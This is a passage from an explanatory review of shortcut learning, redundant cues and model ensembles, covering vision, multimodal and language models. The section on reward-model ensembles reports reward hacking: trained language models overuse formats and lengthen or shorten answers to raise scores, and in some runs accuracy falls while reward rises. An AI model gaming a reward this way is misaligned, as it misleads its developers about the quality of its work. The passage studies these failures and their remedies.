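In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out serious faults in the conflict images. The "texture" also included colour and pieces of shape, and it covered the background as well as the object. The buttons people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

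Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed colour. The table shows the share of original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Shape, 3×3 shuffle | Shape, 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
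| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, which only the finer shuffle breaks up. Better training removed much of this dependence, and CLIP came close to people on every test. But the researchers mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. The cue a network uses also depends heavily on its training data, since networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

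Their results may be compatible with those of Geirhos and colleagues, despite the papers' contradictory titles, because suppressing a cue and reversing it are different tests. In the cow and camel example, the model's output has the right sign when the strong cue is missing but the wrong sign when that cue is reversed. Similarly, a network might do fairly well without texture but still follow texture when it indicates the wrong class.

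Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that people often can't recognize the cues in the original conflict images and agree poorly about the textures. They also criticize the "shape bias" score because it is the same for a model that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% as for one that gets 80% and 20%. They made 6,000 new images in which shape and texture are purer and easier to recognize, and they score sensitivity to each cue separately. The standard ResNet-50's preference for texture then drops from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. Two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, prefer shape.

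Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, those more sensitive to both cues were also more accurate on ImageNet. This is encouraging for the premise because it means training can produce models that use both. It is weaker evidence about robustness, since accuracy was measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the purer images show which cues a model can use rather than which it would follow if they conflicted.

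Training with language may help too. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, while language-guided ones shift towards shape. Like the older test, however, it uses images that combine one class's shape with another's texture, and it may share some of that test's faults. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six models gave an image more weight when an ideal observer would.

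### How reliable the shortcut is

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied how often a shortcut works and measured whether models still learned the better cue. They overlaid a texture on small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object. Each class had its own texture, which matched the object in anything from 10% to 100% of the training images. At 10%, the texture predicts the class no better than guessing. Conflict accuracy is how often a model names the object correctly when the texture belongs to another class.

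In one version, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of seven fixed image representations, from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks. In the other, they trained two whole networks from scratch, then fine-tuned them on data where the texture was highly predictive.

| Texture matches the object | Fixed features: matched images | Fixed features: conflict | Whole networks: conflict | Whole networks: conflict after one epoch of fine-tuning |
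|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 100%, degraded images | 83.6% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

With fixed features, conflict accuracy fell slowly as the texture became more reliable, then collapsed when the texture became perfect. Error-driven learning would produce this pattern, because following a texture that is wrong in a quarter of the images leaves errors that only the object can correct, and those errors disappear once the texture is never wrong. Networks that also had to learn their features did much worse. Even a texture that was right 75% of the time kept them from learning most of what they might have learned about the objects.

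Accuracy on matched images doesn't reveal this problem, because it rises as accuracy on images with conflicting cues falls. Degrading the images didn't help either, since the texture still predicted the label. In one comparison, two classifiers trained on the same fixed features both scored about 89% on matched images. When the cues conflicted, the classifier trained with a texture that matched the label half the time scored 72.5%, while the one trained on degraded images with a texture that always matched scored 3.7%.

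The pattern held for fainter and stronger overlays. It also appeared with textured handwritten digits, where conflict accuracy on fixed features fell from 58.9% to 0.5% as the texture went from a useless cue to a perfect one. Controls with grey textures and random colours ruled out colour as the explanation.

The most worrying results, in the last column of the table, show that fine-tuning can quickly remove robustness gained in earlier training. Networks first trained without a useful texture fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one epoch of fine-tuning, and chose the texture's class 82.7% of the time. After 48 epochs, every network classified every conflict image by its texture.

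Learning about the objects first didn't protect these networks through blocking, which depends on the first cue removing the error. They could name the object only 30.5% of the time, which left plenty of error for the texture to remove. In another experiment by Park and colleagues, a small network that learned digits with a texture matching 25% of the time still scored 63.3% when the cues conflicted, after one epoch of biased fine-tuning. Digits are easier than photographs, so their shapes may have left less error for the texture to remove, though the experiments didn't test this.

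Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to controlled manipulations of this kind. An artificial overlay is easier to learn than most natural backgrounds, so real fine-tuning may reduce robustness more slowly. They conclude that developers must keep shortcuts unreliable throughout training, including fine-tuning.

### Deleting a redundant cue

If training tends to give a shortcut too much weight, removing it from the data might help. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*. They removed the fine detail (high frequencies) from CIFAR-10 images and kept only the patterns that vary slowly across each picture (low frequencies). People can barely see the difference.

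Networks trained on the original images did badly on the filtered ones, while those trained on the filtered images did equally well on both. Training on the filtered images lowered accuracy only slightly, from 93.0% to 89.7% for one network.

To see why, the researchers measured the smallest change in each frequency band that would alter a network's answer. Only the networks trained on the original images, not those trained on filtered ones, were sensitive to small changes in the high frequencies. Training a sensitive network for a few more epochs on filtered images removed the sensitivity.

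This result is awkward for the argument from redundancy, because a model that loses one of two redundant cues should be able to rely on the other. The high frequencies were only missing, rather than misleading, and the low frequencies that remained were enough for a network trained to use them. However, the experiment tested only one shift, which the researchers chose to match the information they had deleted.

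Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that deleting spurious cues can reduce accuracy. In their simplest example, the right answer is $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and a spurious cue $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$ depends on the same two features. The model is trained on one example, with $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, $s=1$ and $y=2$, and gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit it.

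Without the spurious cue, the model learns $2z_1$ and gives no weight to $z_2$, which never varies in the training data. With the cue, it can fit the example with smaller weights by learning $z_1+s$. Substituting for $s$ gives $2z_1+\alpha z_2$, so the model now gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. This is better than ignoring $z_2$ if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and worse outside that range. The spurious cue can therefore help even though it contains no information beyond what is in the other features.

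Khani and Liang also trained models on three real or partly real data sets, with 500 or 1,000 labelled examples each. In one, a network predicted from photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick, with or without an extra input indicating whether they were wearing earrings. Removing the spurious cue lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point or less, but the effect differed greatly between groups.

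| Group | With the earrings cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Neither | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |

Removing the cue improved accuracy for the people for whom it was misleading and reduced accuracy for the others. Khani and Liang also counted a photograph as correct only if the model's answer stayed right whatever value it was given for earrings. The model with the cue scored 66.7% on that measure, while the one without it still scored 82.5%. The two papers' findings therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Deleting a cue lowers accuracy a little while the cue works and prevents a much larger loss when it fails. The small loss may also shrink with more data, as it did when Khani and Liang gave their models more examples of pairs of handwritten digits.

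Their stronger objection is that removing one bad cue may make a model rely more on another. When they removed hair colour from the lipstick task, the model became slightly more dependent on earrings, and accuracy under the strict measure fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. The blocking rule predicts this, because removing one cue leaves more error for the remaining cues, good or bad, to reduce.

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that removing several spurious cues together works better than removing only one. The method uses pairs of images that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the same object on two backgrounds. It identifies how these differences appear in a pretrained network's features and removes them before fitting a classifier. On a set of car pictures with two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object, accuracy in the worst group was higher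 when the method used pairs for both cues than when it used pairs for either one alone. But someone has to know which differences are irrelevant, and noisy pairs can cause the method to discard useful information.

### When a model gets a real spare

A model learns to use redundant cues when its training includes enough cases in which each cue has to work without the others. Making the strongest cue unreliable isn't enough. If the strong cue in the cow and camel example pointed the wrong way in half the training examples, the only weights that always gave the right output would be 0 for the strong cue and 1 for the weak one. The model would still work if the strong cue were reversed, but it would have no other cue to rely on if the weak one failed.

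Hiding each cue in turn works better. Let a third of the examples lack the strong cue, a third lack the weak one, and a third contain both. If the cues contribute $a$ and $b$ to the output when present, the total squared error is proportional to

$$(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2+(a+b-1)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a=b=2/3$. The strong cue's head start now affects only how quickly the model learns. With either cue missing, the output for a cow is 0.67 instead of the 0.1 that remained when the strong cue went missing after ordinary training.

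Ordinary photographs sometimes hide cues in this way, as when a bush covers an animal's body, but they may not do so often enough or for every cue. We therefore can't assume that the premise holds for training in general, though people who choose the data can make it true of particular cues. Even then, training protects the model mainly against missing cues. If one of these two equal cues reverses, the output is $2/3-2/3=0$, and the model can only guess.

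## Whether many unstable cues cancel out or fail together

When a model has learned several good cues, the extra ones are useful only if they still work when the first one fails. Averaging the cues reduces their independent errors, but not errors they all share.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose $n$ cues each give an estimate with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two cues have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of their mean:

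$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

When $r$ isn't negative, we can think of each error as the sum of two parts. One is common to all the cues and has variance $r\sigma^2$. The other is specific to that cue and has variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks only the second part.

The earlier formulas for sight and touch assumed that $r$ was zero, which makes a hundred cues a hundred times as reliable as one. If $r$ is 0.3, the variance for a hundred cues is $0.307\sigma^2$, so together they are only about as reliable as three independent cues. The table gives the equivalent number of independent cues for other values.

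| Correlation between errors | 2 cues | 10 cues | 100 cues | Most that any number can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula covers only variance, but averaging also doesn't reduce any constant bias that the cues share. In addition, errors that have a low correlation in the training data can become more correlated when the environment changes. In daylight, a cow's outline may mislead a classifier when the cow lies down, and its coat may mislead it when muddy, so the two errors are largely unrelated, but at dusk both cues may fail at once.

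### How two wrong models can average to a right answer

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) make the best case for redundancy. They argue that a model can be safer with many different spurious cues than with a few, even though every cue is unstable.

In their example, the training photographs show black dogs on floors, dappled cows on grass and brown camels on sand. One model learns shape and background, and another learns shape and fur. Both are then tested on a brown dog on grass. The first gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, because the cows in training stood on grass. The second gives 0.4 for dog, 0 for cow and 0.6 for camel, because the camels in training were brown. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.3 for camel, so the combined prediction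 is correct.

A combination like this is an ensemble, which averages the outputs or the weights of several models. It worked here because both models had some evidence for the right answer and their wrong answers differed. If the brown dog had been on sand, both models would have answered "camel", and so would the ensemble. In a test with only two classes, such as Waterbirds, there is just one possible wrong answer, so averaging two models' outputs can correct a mistake only if one of the models was right.

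### Counting the votes

Lin and colleagues turn the example into a model with three classes. Invariant cues always point to the right class, and in training the spurious cues do too. In a new environment, each spurious cue keeps its link to a class with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it points to one of the three classes at random, possibly the right one. It therefore points to each wrong class with probability $q=p/3$. The spurious cues change independently, every cue a model has learned counts as one vote, and noise is negligible.

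Take a model with two invariant cues and three spurious ones. The right class always gets at least two votes. It loses if all three spurious cues point to the same wrong class, which has a probability of $2q^3$. It ties if two of them point to one wrong class and the third to the other, which has a probability of $6q^3$. If ties split evenly, the model's error rate is

$$2q^3+\tfrac12\cdot 6q^3=5q^3=\frac{5p^3}{27}.$$

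(The main text of the paper prints $p^3/9$, which is what the ties alone contribute. Its appendix derives $5p^3/27$, and its simulations agree with that.)

Now average this model with another that has learned two different invariant cues and three different spurious ones. The right class has at least four votes, and there are six spurious cues. A wrong class wins if it gets all six, or if it gets five and the sixth goes to the other wrong class. Together these have a probability of $14q^6$. It ties if it gets five and the sixth stays with the right class, or if it gets four and the other two go to the other wrong class. The probability of a tie is

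$$2\left[6q^5(1-2q)+15q^6\right]=12q^5+6q^6.$$

Adding half of this to $14q^6$ gives an error rate of

$$6q^5+17q^6=\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729},$$

which matches the paper's formula. When $p$ is 0.9, accuracy rises from 86.5% for one model to 97.3% for two, so the second model removes four-fifths of the errors. The gain is smaller if the models overlap. When they have one invariant and one spurious cue in common, the ensemble's accuracy is about 95%.

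This depends on the spurious cues breaking separately. Suppose instead that one event breaks them all, so that with probability 0.9 they all move to the same randomly chosen class. That class is wrong two times out of three, so the spurious cues are wrong together 60% of the time. When they are, the wrong class wins by three votes to two in the single model and by six to four in the ensemble, so both are 40% accurate.

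Even occasional shared failures limit the benefit of combining models. If the cues fail together in one environment in ten and separately in the other nine, the error rate is 18.2% for one model and 8.4% for two. Shared failures account for 6 of those 8.4 percentage points, and adding more models would not remove them.

### Spreading the weight

In the example, adding a second model doesn't increase the share of votes that goes to spurious cues. It stays at 60%, divided among six cues instead of three. Giving a single model more spurious cues has a different effect. With two invariant cues and $p$ at 0.9, the same kind of counting gives these error rates:

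| Spurious cues in the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 15.7% |

Each extra cue makes the model worse, because it takes influence from the invariant cues. This eventually reverses. In Lin and colleagues' approximation for larger numbers of cues, accuracy rises with

$$\frac{(1-p)\,n_s+n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $n_v$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of invariant and spurious cues. This expression is lowest when $n_s=n_v/(1-p)$, which is 20 here. Below that number, adding spurious cues alone does harm. The paper also notes that an ensemble can do worse than its better member if the other member has learned no invariant cues.

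The shift in this model is also fairly mild. Even when $p$ is 0.9, each spurious cue points to the right class 40% of the time and to each wrong class 30% of the time, so the right class has the advantage in a large enough vote. But a new environment might push most of the cues towards the same wrong class. If each spurious cue pointed to "cow" for more than five dogs in six, "cow" would get more votes than "dog" on average, even though there are two invariant cues for every three spurious ones. Adding more models of the same kind would then make the wrong answer more certain.

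### Thirty-two coloured patches

Lin and colleagues tested their theory on MultiColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In training, each patch's colour indicates the digit. In testing, each patch takes a random colour with probability $p$, independently of the others. As a control, they made SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches have the same colour and so amount to one cue. They trained small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the outputs of up to 16 of them.

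| Networks averaged | 32 cues, $p=0.7$ | 32 cues, $p=0.8$ | 32 cues, $p=0.9$ | One cue, $p=0.7$ | One cue, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 29.9% | 37.3% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 32.7% | 37.4% | 19.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

With 32 separate cues, averaging helped considerably, and most of the gain came from the first four networks. The researchers blacked out patches one at a time to see which ones each network relied on. Different networks depended on different patches, and the ensemble depended on more of them.

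With one colour, averaging did not help. When $p$ is 0.7, that colour still indicates the right digit 37% of the time, which is almost exactly the networks' accuracy. The networks apparently made no use of the digit's shape, although it was a perfect cue. Shah and colleagues' ensembles failed in the same way, because every network relied on the same simple cue.

The ensembles also left a lot of information unused in the images with 32 cues. When $p$ is 0.9, each patch has a 19% chance of indicating the right digit and a 9% chance of indicating any particular wrong one. By a rough calculation, picking the digit that the most patches indicate would get more than half the images right, compared with 34.5% for an ensemble of 16 networks. Each network gave too much weight to the patches it relied on most, and averaging only partly corrected this.

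These results support the mechanism Lin and colleagues propose, but they don't show that real cues fail separately, because the researchers built separate failures into the images.

### When the members still agree on the shortcut

Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, gives a clearer idea of when ensembles fail. Hidayat put handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. The more backgrounds a digit had, the harder it was for a network to memorize which ones went with it. For testing, Hidayat reassigned the sets, so a background that had always appeared with a three might now appear with a seven.

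| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 32 or more | Over 91% | Little further gain |

The ensemble made a large difference only at intermediate numbers of backgrounds, where the networks presumably relied on the shortcut for different images. With eight backgrounds per digit, the share of answers that followed the background fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. With very few backgrounds, nearly every answer followed the background, so averaging could not help. With 32 or more, the shortcut was so hard to learn that single networks already did well.

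Even this result depended on how Hidayat trained the networks. The main results used squared error. With cross-entropy, which is more common for classifiers, a single network scored about 38% with eight backgrounds per digit, and an ensemble of eight scored about 37%. In another comparison, one larger network beat an ensemble of two smaller ones by 25 points with nearly the same total number of weights, although Hidayat had excluded some training runs that went badly. So when an ensemble helps, training a single model differently might help as much.

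### Averaging CLIP with its fine-tuned self

Most of the evidence from real photographs comes from WiSE-FT, a method that fine-tunes a copy of CLIP on ImageNet and then averages the copy's weights with the original's. This works because the two networks share a starting point. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch often produces a network that does little better than guessing.

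Lin and colleagues compared the versions on ImageNet and five variants: V2 (newly collected photographs), R (artworks and other renditions), A (photographs that had fooled an earlier network), Sketch (sketches), and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions). Their own method, BANG, is in the last column.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
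| V2 | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| A | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Sketch | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% | 54.8% |
| ObjectNet | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| Average of the five variants | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Fine-tuning made CLIP better on ImageNet and on new photographs of the same kind, but worse on the other four variants. WiSE-FT beat both the original and the fine-tuned versions on all six sets. Some of the gain came from images that both versions had got wrong, as the theory predicts. Both versions were right and WiSE-FT was wrong on only about 0.5% of the images in each set.

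BANG addresses a weakness that Lin and colleagues found in WiSE-FT. The fine-tuned model was badly overconfident. On ImageNet-A it was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was over 70%, so it could outvote the original CLIP even when CLIP was right. BANG fine-tunes the copy with less extreme labels and with blends of pairs of images, both of which reduce overconfidence. Better fine-tuning might explain part of BANG's improvement, since the fine-tuned model also did better by itself. But simply scaling down the changes that ordinary fine-tuning had made raised WiSE-FT from 63.0% to 64.1%, which suggests that confidence matters. (The researchers chose the best scale separately for each test set, which flatters that result a little.)

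Nobody has labelled which of CLIP's cues are spurious, so we can't tell from these results why averaging helps. Maps of the image regions that the models relied on suggest that WiSE-FT uses more varied cues than either version alone. But some of the extra cues could be invariant, and those would help even if the errors from unstable cues didn't cancel out.

### Invariant learning

Another approach, invariant learning, tries to remove spurious cues. It trains a model on data from several environments and looks for cues whose link to the label is the same in all of them. If grass predicts "cow" 95% of the time in one valley and 60% of the time in another, the method should discard grass. The best-known version, invariant risk minimization, dates from 2019.

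Theories of invariant learning usually judge a model by its accuracy in the worst environment it could meet, while Lin and colleagues judge their ensembles by average accuracy across environments. Their three-class example shows how much this difference matters.

| New environment, $p=0.9$ | One model | Two models averaged | Invariant cues only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cues fail separately (average) | 86.5% | 97.3% | 100% |
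| Spurious cues fail together (average) | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Worst environment | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the worst environment, every spurious cue points to the same wrong class. If cues fail separately, a second model makes this much less likely, but doesn't reduce the damage when it does happen.

Invariant learning's advantage in the last column depends on the method having found the invariant cues. Lin and colleagues point out that invariant risk minimization has repeatedly failed to beat ordinary training on real data sets. It needs data from a great many environments, and someone usually has to label which environment each example came from. Its guarantees are for linear models, and it is hard to optimize in deep networks. If all the valleys in the training data have grass, nothing in the data will lead the method to discard grass.

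Ensembles are much easier to use because they can be built without knowing which cues are spurious. They are a reasonable choice for someone who expects varied, unrelated changes and cares about average accuracy. If the concern is one particular change, such as moving every camera from pasture to desert, it would be better to collect some photographs from the desert.

### Do separately trained models make separate mistakes?

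Lin and colleagues' example assumes that the two models learn different spurious cues and that those cues break independently. Researchers can't easily check either assumption in a large model, but they can check whether different models make the same mistakes. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models and is not encouraging.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions and ratings of résumés from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

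Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Accurate models might also appear to share an error when they are right and the answer key is wrong. Some models may also be more closely related than they appear. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although nobody had publicly announced a connection between them.

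In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

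Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the correlated-average formula directly. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18$$

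independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

Some items were ambiguous even to people, so a few of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%. The panel was also equivalent to only two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

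Language models' forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

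### What pairwise correlations miss

The correlations between pairs of models' errors don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three models' errors are independent, they are all wrong together one time in eight. If the third model is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both wrong or both right, the errors of any two are still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong together one time in four. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, the errors of any two are again uncorrelated, but all three are never wrong together.

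Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers fail together. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it comes from only 17 problems. No vote among the models, and no system for choosing between them, can be right on those problems. Even a little variety helps, though. When models were about equally good, Chen found that an ensemble with less correlated errors did better than one with highly correlated errors.

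A group of models may answer wrongly even when at least one of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The paper attributes the result to correlated errors, though the majority could also do worse than the best model because weak models get the same vote as strong ones. Unequal quality is a less plausible explanation of Kohli's result, because those nine judges were fairly similar in quality.

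An obvious remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

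Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8% of false claims, and with a correlation of 0.26, they jointly accept 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found these average correlations for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, respectively, when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The actual rate of joint acceptance fell less, from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the internal activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less similar second model may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit.

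None of these studies identifies the cues behind the shared errors. The models may have learned the same cues, or different cues that fail on the same questions. Either way, training models separately doesn't make their errors independent, so an ensemble's size is a poor guide to how robust it is.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors matter more when another system learns to exploit them. To train a language model to give answers that people like, developers often first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can predict which of two answers they would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a spurious cue, such as length, the language model can raise its score by writing longer answers instead of better ones, which researchers call reward hacking.

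Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new data. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

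This disagreement is useful because an answer that exploits a quirk of one reward model will probably score worse with the others. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the five scores in several ways, including one that lowers the combined score when the models disagree. Ensembles were more robust than single reward models. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, before they saw any human preferences, did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

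But the ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. Language models trained for helpfulness overused stock formats, and summaries became too long when the goal was quality and too short when it was factual accuracy. The reward models all overrated these answers, so disagreement between them couldn't reveal the problem. They had learned from the same human preferences, so they could all learn the same misleading patterns.

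*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes both outcomes for a language model trained on the average of $n$ reward models. It shows that if the reward models are unbiased, the language model's true reward approaches the best possible value as $n$ grows, with a shortfall proportional to at most $1/\sqrt n$. With a hundred reward models, the bound on the shortfall is a tenth of what it is with one. If the reward models share a bias, training still converges, but to whatever is best according to the biased average.

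*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on school mathematics problems, using the judgments of several other models as the reward. The ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, just as it had with one evaluator. Training favours answers that the evaluators overrate, so even a rare error shared by the evaluators can become common once a model learns to produce answers that trigger it.

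## Models with several kinds of input

Separately trained models may share errors partly because they learn from similar data. A model with both a camera and a microphone might do better because its inputs arrive by different physical routes. Fog blurs the picture without muffling the sound, and street noise does the reverse. Models that take several types of input, or modalities, are called multimodal, and they are the closest machine parallel to a person who both sees and hears.

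### Where the inputs meet

Multimodal models differ in how early they combine their inputs. In early fusion, the model joins raw or lightly processed inputs and then processes them together. For example, it can add a depth map to the red, green and blue values of each pixel. In late fusion, each input passes through its own network, called an encoder, before the model combines the results. The model may average the answers based on each input, or join the encoders' features and pass them to a final trained layer. Some designs add a gate, a learned number that controls how much of one input gets through. Of these methods, averaging the answers is most similar to the account in which people average separate estimates from sight and touch.

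Cross-attention lets the inputs influence each other along the way. Suppose a model reads a sentence about a photograph. It computes a "query" vector $q_i$ for each word, and a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$ for each patch of the picture. Word $i$ then receives

$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The word "dog" can therefore draw mostly on patches that show a dog. The weights $a_{ij}$ always add up to one, so each word takes in something from the picture even when the picture is blank.

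### One input crowds out another

Training the encoders together can leave one of them weak, because they all learn from a single shared error. The encoder for whichever input is easiest to learn may remove most of that error before the others have learned much. Researchers call this modality competition. It resembles gradient starvation, but occurs between whole inputs.

The damage can be large. *Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven existing training methods, most of them designed to reduce this imbalance, on naming the emotion in clips of actors from the face and the voice. Depending on the training method, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time from the voice alone and 38% to 70% from the face alone. So the face was potentially the better cue, but several methods learned it poorly. With both inputs, the method with the worst face encoder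 scored 67.4% and the one with the best scored 77.7%.

An encoder can also learn many features that don't hold when conditions change. Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, describe a model that learns to recognize cutting from videos of quiet home kitchens. In these videos, the sound of the knife always coincides with its visible movement, so the model can learn that coincidence instead of what a moving knife looks like or how chopping sounds. The coincidence no longer holds in a noisy commercial kitchen.

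They looked for this effect in EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos people recorded while cooking. For each encoder, they measured how similar its features were when the same action took place in familiar and unfamiliar kitchens. The similarity was 14% to 29% lower for encoders trained jointly than for those trained alone. The difference was smaller in a second test, in which a simple classifier could tell from the video features which kitchen a clip came from 82.7% of the time after joint training and 81.9% after separate training. Encoders trained alone therefore also depended heavily on the kitchen, and joint training seems to have made an existing problem somewhat worse.

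### Do more inputs help in new places?

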